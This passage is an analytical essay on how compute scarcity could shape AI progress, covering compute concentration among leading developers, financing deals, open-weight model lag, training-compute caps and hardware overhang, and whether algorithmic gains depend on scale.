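The idea that scarce compute would make AI developers turn to efficiency is several years old. In *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn and Musser (2022) started from OpenAI's 2018 finding that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than 11-fold a year. They calculated that if this growth continued and compute did not get cheaper, the largest training run would cost more than the US gross domestic product by June 2026. If compute per dollar doubled every two years, that point would be delayed only until May 2027.

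The supply of chips set a similar limit. According to *AI and Compute*, by the end of 2025 the trend would require every GPU in every data centre to work on a single model for three years. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years and that the slowdown might already have begun, since GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the compute that the trend predicted for the largest model at the time. They expected further progress to rely more on better algorithms, more efficient hardware and specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. They doubted that these would fully make up for slower growth in compute, and advised governments to invest in researchers as well as computing power.

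They were right that 11-fold annual growth could not last. Epoch AI found that training compute in the deep-learning era doubled more slowly, about every six months. But growth near that rate continued for years after the report, because companies were willing to pay for it. The old trend implied a training run costing over $450 million by the end of 2021. OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 cost about that much combined. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute of all kinds in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

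Developers did turn to efficiency, but they also kept buying more compute. On the scale that Ho, Denain and colleagues built, the best models' rate of improvement rose from about 0.35 units a year before April 2024 to 0.69 afterwards. AI can therefore advance faster even when training compute grows more slowly than it did in the 2010s. But the leading developers' total compute was still growing quickly in those years, so the forecast's failure is no evidence about what they could do with a fixed amount.

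### Gains made while compute was growing

The main objection to the fixed-compute calculation is that it relies on savings made while developers were running more experiments and larger training runs every year. Without that growth, the savings might have been smaller. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. If so, developers need large experiments to learn which ideas work. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) also attributes most of the measured gains to a few changes whose benefits depend on scale, so some of what looks like progress in methods may be an effect of growing compute.

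Tadepalli estimates that staff at the leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022, while models have become about 2.5 times as efficient each year, so each doubling of research effort has brought only slightly more than one doubling of efficiency. A developer that froze both its chips and its staff would probably see its methods improve more slowly, unless AI systems did the work that new staff would have done. The estimated efficiency gain per doubling of research effort ranges widely, from less than half a doubling to two and a half, and Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute used for experiments.

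However, scarcity gives researchers a stronger reason to look for savings. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) argues that researchers organise their work around efficiency once further progress becomes expensive. Past rates of efficiency gain could then understate what a developer with rationed compute would achieve, and the efficient models that Chinese companies have built under export controls may be an example. Historical trends alone can't settle this. A better test is to train models with old and new methods at several scales and measure how much of the saving remains when the compute is small.

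## The view that scarcity leaves the frontier to a few firms

Some people expect that if compute is rationed by price, most of the world's supply will go to the few firms that earn the most from it, leaving less for weaker rivals, start-ups and universities. The frontier could then advance at nearly its old pace for some years despite the shortage, with fewer organisations working on it.

### Bidding for a chip-hour

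Suppose a cloud company rents out AI chips at $4 an hour. One customer earns $12 from each hour by selling access to a popular model, and another earns $5 with a weaker one, so both make a profit. Demand then outgrows supply and the rent rises to $6. The first customer still makes $6 an hour, but the second loses $1 and gives up its chips, which the first is willing to rent. The rent stops rising once enough customers have left.

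These numbers are invented, but the real gap in earnings is wide. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* (August 2026), Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said that computing capacity typically rented for $10 million to $15 million a year per megawatt of power, while Anthropic's revenue had reached as much as $50 million per megawatt. He said that almost anyone could cover the ordinary rent by downloading an open-weight model and selling its output. The leaders therefore have many small competitors for chips, but they can pay several times the ordinary rent and still make money.

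The leading firms' profits can then pay for more compute. A developer that spends $10 on inference and takes in $50 has up to $40 left for training, before salaries and other costs. A better model earns more per chip-hour, so its developer can bid higher for the next batch of chips. Anthropic's annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12) rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026. By July, Anthropic and OpenAI together had reached about $100 billion, according to *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026). Such growth also attracts investors and lenders. If the savings from new methods grow with the size of the training run, the leaders also gain more from each new method.

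Suppliers can take part of this profit by raising their own prices. Patel says SpaceX, which had chips ready to use when few others did, charged Anthropic and Google $25 million to $40 million per megawatt. He expects chip and memory makers to raise prices too, some much faster than others. Higher prices leave the leaders with less of their earnings to spend on training.

The shortage could also affect the leaders' own customers. Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic to use a growing share of their compute for research, because a chip-hour used to build a better model may be worth more to them than one they sell. They might also keep their best models to themselves for months, which would leave outsiders with older models as well as fewer chips.

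Firms can outbid each other only for chips that are on the market, and cloud contracts often last five years. This hardly limited the leading firms in 2025, because about two-thirds of the world's AI compute was new. If chip production collapsed, far fewer chips would come up for rent, and the existing division of compute among firms would be harder to change. Compute should therefore concentrate fastest when supply is growing quickly but demand is growing even faster.

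### Who had the chips at the end of 2025

The five best-supplied developers probably used less than half of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's total, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI together had 20% to 30%, and that the AI labs inside Google and Meta had roughly another 15%. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) and the accompanying announcement gave more detailed estimates in September. The table shows the median estimates in H100-equivalents.

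| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Growth | Share of world compute, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 4.5-fold | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 3.8-fold | 10% |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 5.7-fold | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 4.0-fold | 6% |
| xAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 3.0-fold | 4% |

The five had 38% of the total if 16 million H100-equivalents were running, which assumes that chips are first used three months after they are sold. If the delay is six months, only about 12 million were running and the five had about half. The estimates for Google and Meta are especially rough, because neither company publishes how it divides its chips. DeepMind could have had anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

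Compute at four of the five probably grew faster than the world's total, which tripled in 2025. Some of the compute held by others ran the systems that choose social media posts and advertisements, and some went to smaller AI developers or to models for biology and robotics. The leaders' compute can keep growing faster than the world's total as long as they can outbid these users.

Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly all the compute they used.

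### How long the leaders can outgrow the world

To show how quickly the room could run out, Epoch AI imagines two firms that start with 20% of the world's compute. Theirs grows fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold, so their share rises by a third each year:

share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

The two firms' share doubles to 40% in about two and a half years and reaches 80% in just under five. After five and a half years they would have all the world's compute, which is impossible, so their growth has to slow before then. If the world's compute grows only 2.5-fold a year, closer to the recent trend in additions, the two firms reach 40% in 18 months and 80% in three years. Five firms that start with 38% and grow as in the original example would reach 100% in under three and a half years.

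After that, the leaders' compute can grow only as fast as the world's total. If Whitfill and colleagues are right that progress slows when compute growth slows, concentration would only have delayed the slowdown at the frontier by a few years, while leaving fewer chips for everyone else.

The leaders could avoid this slowdown only if the world built chips much faster. For their computing power to keep growing fourfold a year, the amount the world adds each year would have to grow just as fast. Computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, so spending would have to rise 2.7-fold a year (4 divided by 1.5). Epoch AI expects annual spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion in 2026, or almost 1% of world output. If spending were $1 trillion in 2027, it would have to reach $2.7 trillion in 2028, $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, which is more than half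 of the US economy's current annual output. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up the economy.

### Patel's forecast for 2028

Patel expects the two leaders, OpenAI and Anthropic, to gain share faster than in Epoch AI's illustration, which would give them about 40% in late 2028. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that they would control most of the world's usable compute by then. Each began 2026 with about two gigawatts or slightly less, and he expected each to end the year with more than five. He estimates that the world will add 30 gigawatts of capacity in 2026, 50 in 2027 and roughly 70 in 2028, and that the two firms will take about 30% of the 2026 additions and 40% to 50% of those in 2027. The newest chips do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation, so firms that buy mostly new chips gain computing power faster than they add gigawatts.

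The forecast requires the two firms to take well over half the additions in 2028. If they took half of all new chips every year, their share of the total would approach 50% but never pass it. Suppose we ignore every chip made before 2026 and give the two firms 30% of the additions in 2026 and 45% in 2027. They would have 31.5 of 80 gigawatts at the end of 2027, and would need about 62% of the 2028 additions to reach half the total. If 2028 chips are much better than earlier ones, the required share is somewhat lower, but still above 50%.

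The 2027 figure is based largely on contracts the companies have already signed, while the 2028 figure depends on how much they can bid. Patel discussed an even more extreme case, in which they reach a combined 100 gigawatts by the end of 2028, and called it a very aggressive goal. They would need 70% to 80% of that year's additions, and he thought rents would have to rise to between $25 million and $50 million per megawatt. Even then, Google, Meta and Amazon might not agree to sell that much capacity.

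Patel also pointed out that the leaders can outbid others only while they sell much better models. If regulators or the leaders' own safety concerns stop them from releasing their best models, their revenue per megawatt stalls and competitors catch up. When he spoke, OpenAI was holding back its Astra model, which it has since released. A long delay in releasing such models would slow concentration even if no law rationed chips.

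### Borrowing against future revenue

Even the firms with the highest earnings per chip need far more money than they have. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces how Anthropic financed a planned $50 billion expansion, which it announced in November 2025 when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders supplied nearly $50 billion for the project, much of it before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

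About $34.5 billion of this debt pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips. A company that exists only for this deal borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which gains business when more TPUs go into use, covers much of the loss on $30 billion of the debt. Lenders charge 5.75% on most of the debt that Broadcom supports and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that Broadcom doesn't support, which the company repays last. A further $15.2 billion pays for five data centres, where Google has promised to cover part of the rent if the tenant defaults.

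Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute at the frontier. The evidence is good for Anthropic, since lenders committed money while its revenue was still small. It is weaker for other developers, because Broadcom and Google had a commercial reason to help a large buyer of TPUs. A developer without such a partner would probably pay more than 8.5% interest, if it could borrow at all.

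After a panel with executives from the cloud companies Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, The Information instead described capital as the main bottleneck, with a gigawatt of capacity costing as much as $50 billion. Both accounts can be right if lenders are eager to finance the leaders but wary of smaller firms. The shortage of capital would then push the industry towards a few large developers.

### Start-ups and universities

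A few start-ups can still rent chips on a large scale. Reflection AI, which develops its own models, agreed in 2026 to rent chips from SpaceX for $150 million a month, or $1.8 billion a year. Very few start-ups could raise that much. Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 chips, or about 280,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's estimate. If Reflection pays the same price per chip, it gets about 46,000 H100-equivalents, which is 4% of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

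University researchers are worse placed because they usually earn nothing from the computing they rent, so they have no extra revenue to bid with when rents rise. A research group with $1 million a year to spend could rent about 80 H100-equivalents at the ordinary prices Patel describes, or about 25 at the price Google pays SpaceX. A training run that takes 100 days on 10,000 H100s would take 34 years on 80.

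Patel estimates that Anthropic used a little under 200 megawatts for about two months to pretrain its Mythos model. At ordinary rents this would cost $330 million to $500 million, not counting earlier experiments. Universities can study open-weight models and test ideas in small training runs, but they can't check whether those ideas still work at frontier scale.

### Chips without a leading model

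Developers with similar numbers of chips have had different results, which suggests that compute alone does not secure a place at the frontier. At the end of 2024, Anthropic, xAI and Meta's AI division each had between 200,000 and 250,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's median estimates, a difference well within the margin of error. Less than two years later, Anthropic was one of the two leaders in revenue, and xAI was renting chips to Anthropic.

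xAI had built two large data centres in Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, mainly for its own Grok models. It became part of SpaceX in February 2026. In May SpaceX leased the whole of Colossus 1, with more than 220,000 chips, to Anthropic, and added part of Colossus 2 soon afterwards, for $1.25 billion a month in total. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the two companies' filings and found that later agreements raise this to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity. SpaceX's largest customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter.

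Musk has told SpaceX's staff that the company is falling behind in AI and that the most important measure is how much money each chip earns, according to a New York Times account cited in *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Faisal, 2026). Leasing the chips to Anthropic makes sense by that measure, since Anthropic could earn more from them than Grok did. The bidding mechanism therefore worked much as its proponents expect, but the chips came from a firm that had plenty of them.

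SpaceX probably had other reasons for leasing out Colossus 1. Constantin (2026) cites a Bloomberg report in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* that communication delays and mismatched chips made it hard to connect the site to SpaceX's other data centres. Alderson (2026) suspects in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* that SpaceX also wanted the rental income on its books before it sold shares to the public. These reasons help to explain why SpaceX leased out this particular site, but not why its models had fallen behind.

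A lack of chips does not explain that either. By Epoch AI's estimate, SpaceX still had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents for its own AI lab in mid-2026, after the first lease to Anthropic. Anthropic had started the year with only slightly more. SpaceX's data centres also had about a gigawatt of capacity in March, five times what Patel thinks Anthropic needed to pretrain Mythos. SpaceX had enough computing power for a training run of that size, so it must have lacked something else, such as better methods, better data or the results of earlier experiments.

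Google and Meta are less clear examples. At the end of 2025 Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents and Meta about 2.3 million, while OpenAI used 1.7 million and Anthropic 1.2 million. But Google rents out many of its chips, including some to Anthropic, and Google and Meta both need chips for advertising. Their AI labs therefore had far less compute than the companies owned, and Meta's lab probably had less than Anthropic. Google's lab, DeepMind, is a better test because it probably had more compute than Anthropic. In May 2026 Epoch AI still judged it to be behind both OpenAI and Anthropic in AI agents for programming, which accounted for much of that year's revenue growth.

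A shortage therefore seems to favour firms that already have models people will pay for, and having the most chips is not enough. But all five of these developers were among the best supplied in the world, so we can't infer from their record how a firm with a tenth of their compute would fare.

The leaders' position is also less secure than their share of compute suggests, because they rent so much of it from competitors. From early 2027, SpaceX can end its leases to Anthropic with 90 days' notice. If Grok improved enough to earn more per chip than Anthropic pays in rent, SpaceX would have good reason to take the chips back.

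## The view that followers catch up anyway

The cost of training a program to classify photographs in ImageNet, a standard test set, with 93% accuracy fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) use this example in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* to explain why abilities that only rich developers can afford at first later spread to others. A shortage may leave most of the world's chips with a few firms, but reproducing any given ability of their models soon takes far fewer chips.

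### Two effects of better efficiency

As chips and methods improve, reaching a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can do it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. The same budget also produces a better model, which they call the performance effect. This second effect helps the leader as well as everyone else.

Suppose a large laboratory, a mid-sized company and a hobbyist each spend a constant amount on training, and some new ability is beyond all three. The laboratory gains the ability after one round of improvements, the company after another, and the hobbyist later still. By then the laboratory has moved on to abilities that the other two lack, so its lead can persist even though each ability spreads.

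The lead shrinks when performance has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so more compute gains the leader almost nothing on that task while others catch up. But in stock trading or a lawsuit, a model is valuable because it beats an opponent, so even a small lead can be worth a great deal.

Real leaders also raise their spending every year and keep many of their methods secret, and both widen the gap. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but revealed almost none of this about GPT-4 in 2023. But followers don't have to train everything themselves, since they can pay to use the leader's model or download an open-weight one.

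### How long a hundredfold gap lasts

If a follower's compute is fixed and methods improve at a steady rate, the time it needs to reproduce a capability is

years = log(R) / log(g)

where R is the compute the capability took originally, divided by the compute the follower has, and g is the yearly gain in efficiency. Take a capability that cost 10^26 FLOP and a developer limited to 10^24, which is about 39 days' work for 1,000 H100s at 30% of their peak speed. R is 100. If efficiency triples every year, the developer needs 4.2 years, and if it rises tenfold, two years.

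The last column of the table is for a developer with a fixed budget, who also benefits as compute per dollar grows 1.5-fold each year.

| Yearly gain from methods | Years to catch up, operations fixed | Years to catch up, budget fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6.6 | 4.2 |
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| 6-fold | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 1.7 |

Higher prices delay the follower but are unlikely to stop it. If rents rise by 30% a year and its budget stays the same, the follower gets 23% fewer chip-hours each year. If methods improve threefold a year, its effective compute still grows 2.3-fold annually, and it closes the hundredfold gap in five and a half years. Its effective compute would shrink only if it lost more than two-thirds of its chip-hours every year.

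The calculation assumes that new methods save as much in small training runs as in large ones, and that followers learn about them. If either assumption is only partly true, the follower improves more slowly than the leader. If it improves twofold a year, it needs 6.6 years.

The follower also reaches only the level the leader had at the start, and it can fall further behind in the meantime. If the leader's training compute grows fivefold a year, its runs are about 850 times as large after 4.2 years, and the gap in raw compute has grown from 100-fold to 85,000-fold. The follower starts out 1.7 years behind, because the leader's effective compute, growing 15-fold a year, takes that long to grow 100-fold. When the follower matches the leader's original capability, it is 4.2 years behind.

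### Diminishing returns to scale

Falling further behind in compute may not matter much if the leader's extra compute achieves little. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that even a developer whose spending grows exponentially will eventually have little advantage over one whose spending never grows.

They start from a formula for a model's error in predicting text when its developer divides compute well between the size of the model and the amount of data:

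L = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

The 1.7 is error that no model can remove, because text is not perfectly predictable. The rest shrinks as effective compute C grows, but each tenfold increase in C removes only about 30% of what is left. Gundlach and colleagues then compare two developers that both start with $1,000, enough for about 10^20 FLOP. For both, hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and methods improve 2.8-fold. The follower's budget stays at $1,000, while the leader's grows about 3.6-fold a year. The follower's effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year and the leader's grows 14-fold.

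| Years | Leader's budget | Follower's error | Leader's error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 2.15 | 1.95 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 1.80 | 1.71 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 1.74 | 1.70 | 0.03 |

The gap peaks after about 3.3 years and then shrinks, although the leader spends more and more. By year 15, the leader outspends the follower almost 200 million to one, but its lead is a sixth of what it was at the peak. The date of the peak depends on how quickly returns diminish. With an older estimate, in which the error falls much more slowly as compute grows, the gap peaks after about ten years.

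People who only want to run models, not train them, benefit even sooner. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the model size a fixed inference budget can run, counting efficiency gains, grows ninefold a year. They also found that, in actual scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, the best models costing between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens had come much closer to the best models at any price. When they compared models by number of parameters, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap appeared to stay constant or even grow. The evidence therefore supports convergence better for users than for developers with small training budgets.

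The argument also depends on both developers learning from the same fixed body of human text, which a model can get only so good at predicting. Developers have produced many of the gains since 2024 by having models practise tasks or learn from data that other models write, and Gundlach and colleagues say they are unsure what happens in those cases. A tiny difference in average error can also hide a large difference in ability, because only a few words in a large body of text depend on, say, getting arithmetic right.

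### Abilities without a ceiling

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) is the main reply. It came a year later, and its five authors include all three who wrote the original paper. It shows that the result depends on how capability is measured. If a measure has an upper limit, such as 100% on an exam, the gap always closes in the end, because both developers approach the same limit. If a measure has no limit, the gap closes only if the measure grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. The time horizon grows far faster than that.

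The same two models can converge on one measure and diverge on another. Suppose every step of a task has to succeed, and the follower's model fails on 1% of steps while the leader's fails on 0.1%. They complete ten-step tasks 90% and 99% of the time, and the longest tasks they complete half the time have 69 and 693 steps. If both models then fail a tenth as often, their success rates on ten-step tasks rise to 99% and 99.9%, a difference hardly anyone would notice. But the longest tasks they complete half the time now have 693 and 6,931 steps, so the leader's advantage has grown from about 600 steps to over 6,000.

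A programmer who checks an AI's work every hour cares about its success rate on one-hour tasks and will eventually find the cheap model good enough, but a company that wants to hand over a month-long project cares about the horizon and will keep paying for the leader's model. If the horizon follows the power law that Whitfill and colleagues estimated, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's effective compute has a horizon about an eighth as long as the leader's. That fraction stays the same if the compute gap does, and shrinks if the gap grows.

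Fogelson and colleagues expect abilities to be widely available in some fields and concentrated in others. They also warn that a gap that must eventually close can widen for years first. For a developer deciding whether to stay in business during a shortage, those years may matter more than the eventual closing of the gap. Secrecy can lengthen this period, because followers benefit only from the improvements that reach them. But as long as some improvements reach them, the gap still closes on a measure with a ceiling.

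### The open-weight lag

Open-weight models are a direct test of this view, because their developers mostly have less compute than the leaders. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

Epoch AI measured the lag on its Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. For each day from January 1 to May 28, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Since the scores are uncertain, they recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results. An open model counted as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations. This test is generous, and the lag grows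 to six months if the open model's central estimate has to exceed the closed model's.

These models were trained with very different amounts of compute. By Epoch AI's estimates, the Chinese company Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released in January 2026. OpenAI used roughly 6.6 × 10^25 to train GPT-5, though Epoch AI calls that figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 and GPT-5 scored 150, a difference well within the margin of error. By the catch-up formula, closing an 11-fold gap takes about a year if methods improve tenfold annually, and more than two years if they improve threefold. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5. Moonshot's methods may have been better than average, or it may have saved compute through distillation.

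Public benchmarks probably make open models look better than they are. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The lag also varies with the task. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open model at hacking and computer security, more than half a year behind. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months in the same field, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

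No public comparison includes models that the leading companies have not released. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, an open model that appears four months behind is really seven months behind. If companies delayed releases longer for safety or commercial reasons, the published lag would shrink even if the true lag stayed the same.

### Yesterday's frontier and today's

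A lag of a few months does not by itself mean near parity, because lag measures the age of the frontier model that the follower has matched, not the distance to the best model available now. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives both. On December 3, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any open-weight model on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, at 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and by December 3 Anthropic had Claude Fable 5.2, with 368 points. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4, and it grew by a day every day after that because no better open model appeared.

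A given lag matters more when the frontier moves faster. When time horizons doubled every seven months, a model four months behind could do tasks about two-thirds as long as the leader's. At the recent pace of a doubling every 3.6 months, a model with the same lag can do tasks less than half as long. The gap in ability can therefore grow even if the lag in months stays the same. If a shortage of compute slowed the frontier, the same lag would mean a smaller gap.

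Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months on METR's time-horizon data, but that their horizons double every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Mozilla promotes open software, and its doubling time for closed models is longer than the latest one of 3.6 months, so the finding that open models are catching up may already be out of date.

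For many purposes, a model that only matches the best earlier models is good enough. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding jobs that had brought Anthropic most of its growth. This threatens the leading companies' ability to outbid others for chips. If a cheap model can do the work that used to require a leading model equally well, these companies must earn their margin from tasks that only the newest models can do. So far they have kept finding such tasks.

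Open weights spread the ability to do a task more widely than the ability to do it on a large scale, because running a model still takes chips. The weights of the largest open models fill about a terabyte, so holding one in memory takes at least 13 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes each. A university department or a small company can obtain that many, but not the tens of thousands used in a frontier training run. A company that wants to serve millions of users, however, competes for the same scarce inference compute as everyone else.

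### Legal limits that have to keep falling

The efficiency gains that help a small developer catch up also weaken laws meant to slow AI by limiting compute. Gundlach and colleagues note that in 2025, US and EU policy focused on models trained with more than 10^26 and 10^25 FLOP, respectively. Those thresholds mainly determined which models needed extra scrutiny. A stricter law could forbid any training run above a threshold to prevent a capability that governments consider too dangerous. As methods improve, that capability takes less compute, so the threshold would have to fall to keep preventing it.

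*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how long such a law could work. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to developing more powerful AI. The plan he considers would prohibit training above a threshold, move all large groups of AI chips into data centres that inspectors monitor, and track new chips from the factory. People could keep using existing models. He reports estimates that efficiency improves between threefold and 60-fold a year, and the threshold could eventually fall below what inspectors can detect. In the extreme case, a single consumer graphics card would be enough to train a dangerous model.

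To see how soon this might happen, suppose the dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP today. A hidden group of 100 H100s running at 30% of peak speed performs about 10^24 FLOP in a year, and a single H100 about 10^22.

| Yearly gain from methods | Years until 100 hidden H100s are enough | Years until one H100 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 60-fold | 1.1 | 2.2 |

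Developers could also evade the law by spreading one training run over many small sites, each below the size that inspectors monitor. Governments could respond by monitoring smaller sites or limiting how much memory unmonitored sites may have, but either measure would make enforcement more intrusive.

Barnett therefore thinks that a halt lasting more than a few months would also need restrictions on research into better methods. Inspectors might track leading researchers and interview them regularly. He considers this difficult but not hopeless, because few people can advance the frontier and a secret programme that hired them would attract attention. If AI systems could do the research themselves, watching people would achieve much less.

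The table assumes that methods would improve as fast under a cap as they do now. If Whitfill and colleagues are right that experiments limit research, a cap that also froze experimental compute would somewhat slow the improvements in methods that weaken it. One version of their equation implies that methods would then become about 14 times as efficient in ten years, so the threshold would have to fall only from 10^26 to about 7 × 10^24. But a cap on only the size of single training runs would do little to slow these improvements, because developers could still run as many small experiments as they liked.

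Barnett thinks it is very important to act before anyone trains a dangerous model. Training may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run the trained model, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy is gone. Pilz and colleagues similarly expect a pause to work best while few developers have access to the capability, because the longer the pause lasts, the more developers could break it. They see the time between a leader's discovery and its spread mainly as a chance to prepare, for example by using the leader's better models to find and fix software flaws before attackers with weaker models exploit them.

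### When a cap is lifted

Opponents of caps often argue that chips would pile up while the cap was in force. Once it ended, developers could use all of them at once, and AI would improve in a sudden jump that left governments and safety researchers less time to react than steady growth would. People call this unused potential a "hardware overhang".

The size of the jump depends mostly on how many chips the world makes while the cap is in place. Suppose governments hold the largest training run at 10^26 FLOP from the end of 2025 to the end of 2028. The world's stock of compute triples in that time if yearly additions stay flat, and grows 17-fold if they keep growing 2.5-fold a year. If the largest possible run grows in proportion to the stock, training compute can jump 3-fold to 17-fold when the cap ends. At the usual 15-fold yearly growth of effective compute, that equals 5 to 13 months of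 progress in a single generation of models. The jump would lengthen time horizons by a factor of about 1.6 to 3.6, by Whitfill and colleagues' estimate.

The jump would be larger if researchers had spent those years collecting ideas that work only in big training runs. OpenAI's improvement in pretraining around March 2026 may have been a small example of this. A developer could also divert chips from serving customers for a few months to train an even larger model.

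Supporters of caps can answer that the jump only recovers part of the progress that the cap prevented. Without a cap, training runs growing fivefold a year would have become 125 times as large over the same three years. AI after the jump would still be less advanced than it would have been without the cap, and safety researchers would have had three more years to study models that were changing more slowly. How much this helps depends on whether the researchers can learn what they need from weaker models, which is one of the main points the two sides disagree on.

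Fewer chips might also accumulate than the calculation assumes. Companies buy chips partly to train larger models, and would probably order fewer if the law forbade such training. This argument is weaker for a plan like Barnett's, which lets people keep using existing models, because factories would keep making chips to meet unmet demand for inference. Companies could later use those chips for training.

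Governments could avoid a single leap by raising the limit on training runs in stages. They might double it every six months, for instance, and stop if tests of the new models went badly. Barnett's plan would let them do this, since all large groups of chips would be in monitored data centres. His restrictions on research would also leave fewer untried ideas to apply once larger runs were allowed.

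Ending the restrictions gradually requires governments to keep cooperating until the last ones are lifted. Barnett warns that countries expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand, and that some might refuse to let inspectors into military data centres. If an agreement broke down, a country with a large hidden stock could immediately start its biggest possible training run, and its rivals would have a strong reason to do the same.

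## Do better methods themselves depend on more compute?

*Attention Is All You Need* introduced the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in 2017. Every model in the paper was trained on one machine with eight graphics chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the total compute at about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which a single H100 can perform in a day and a half. The Transformer took little compute to discover, but it saves much more compute in large training runs than in small ones, so developers got most of the benefit only after they had built far bigger data centres.

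Researchers may therefore need large experiments to find a better method, or large training runs to save much compute with it. When a company moves chips from experiments to serving customers, its researchers become less likely to find better methods. If the size of training runs is capped, researchers can still find these methods, but the methods may save less compute.

### Two curves with different slopes

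Most estimates of algorithmic progress assume that a better method saves the same fraction of compute in small and large training runs. Ho, Denain and colleagues assumed this for their capability scale and left the alternative to later work. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested the assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small models with old and new methods.

They first took a modern Transformer and removed its innovations one at a time, measuring how much more compute it then needed to predict text equally well. No single innovation had cut the compute needed by as much as fourfold, and most had cut it by far less. The savings also overlap. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that multiplying the separate savings from the main changes since 2017 gives 3.5-fold, but the changes together saved only 1.3-fold.

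Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found that the innovations they removed reduce the compute needed for small runs by less than a factor of 10. Based on other published work, they estimate that innovations they did not test contribute another factor of less than 10. The combined reduction would be less than 100-fold, whereas the 2024 study of 231 language models implied a 22,000-fold reduction between 2012 and 2023.

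To look for the rest, they compared how Transformers and LSTMs improve with scale. An LSTM is the older kind of network that the Transformer replaced. It reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read. They trained both kinds in a range of sizes, up to about 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each:

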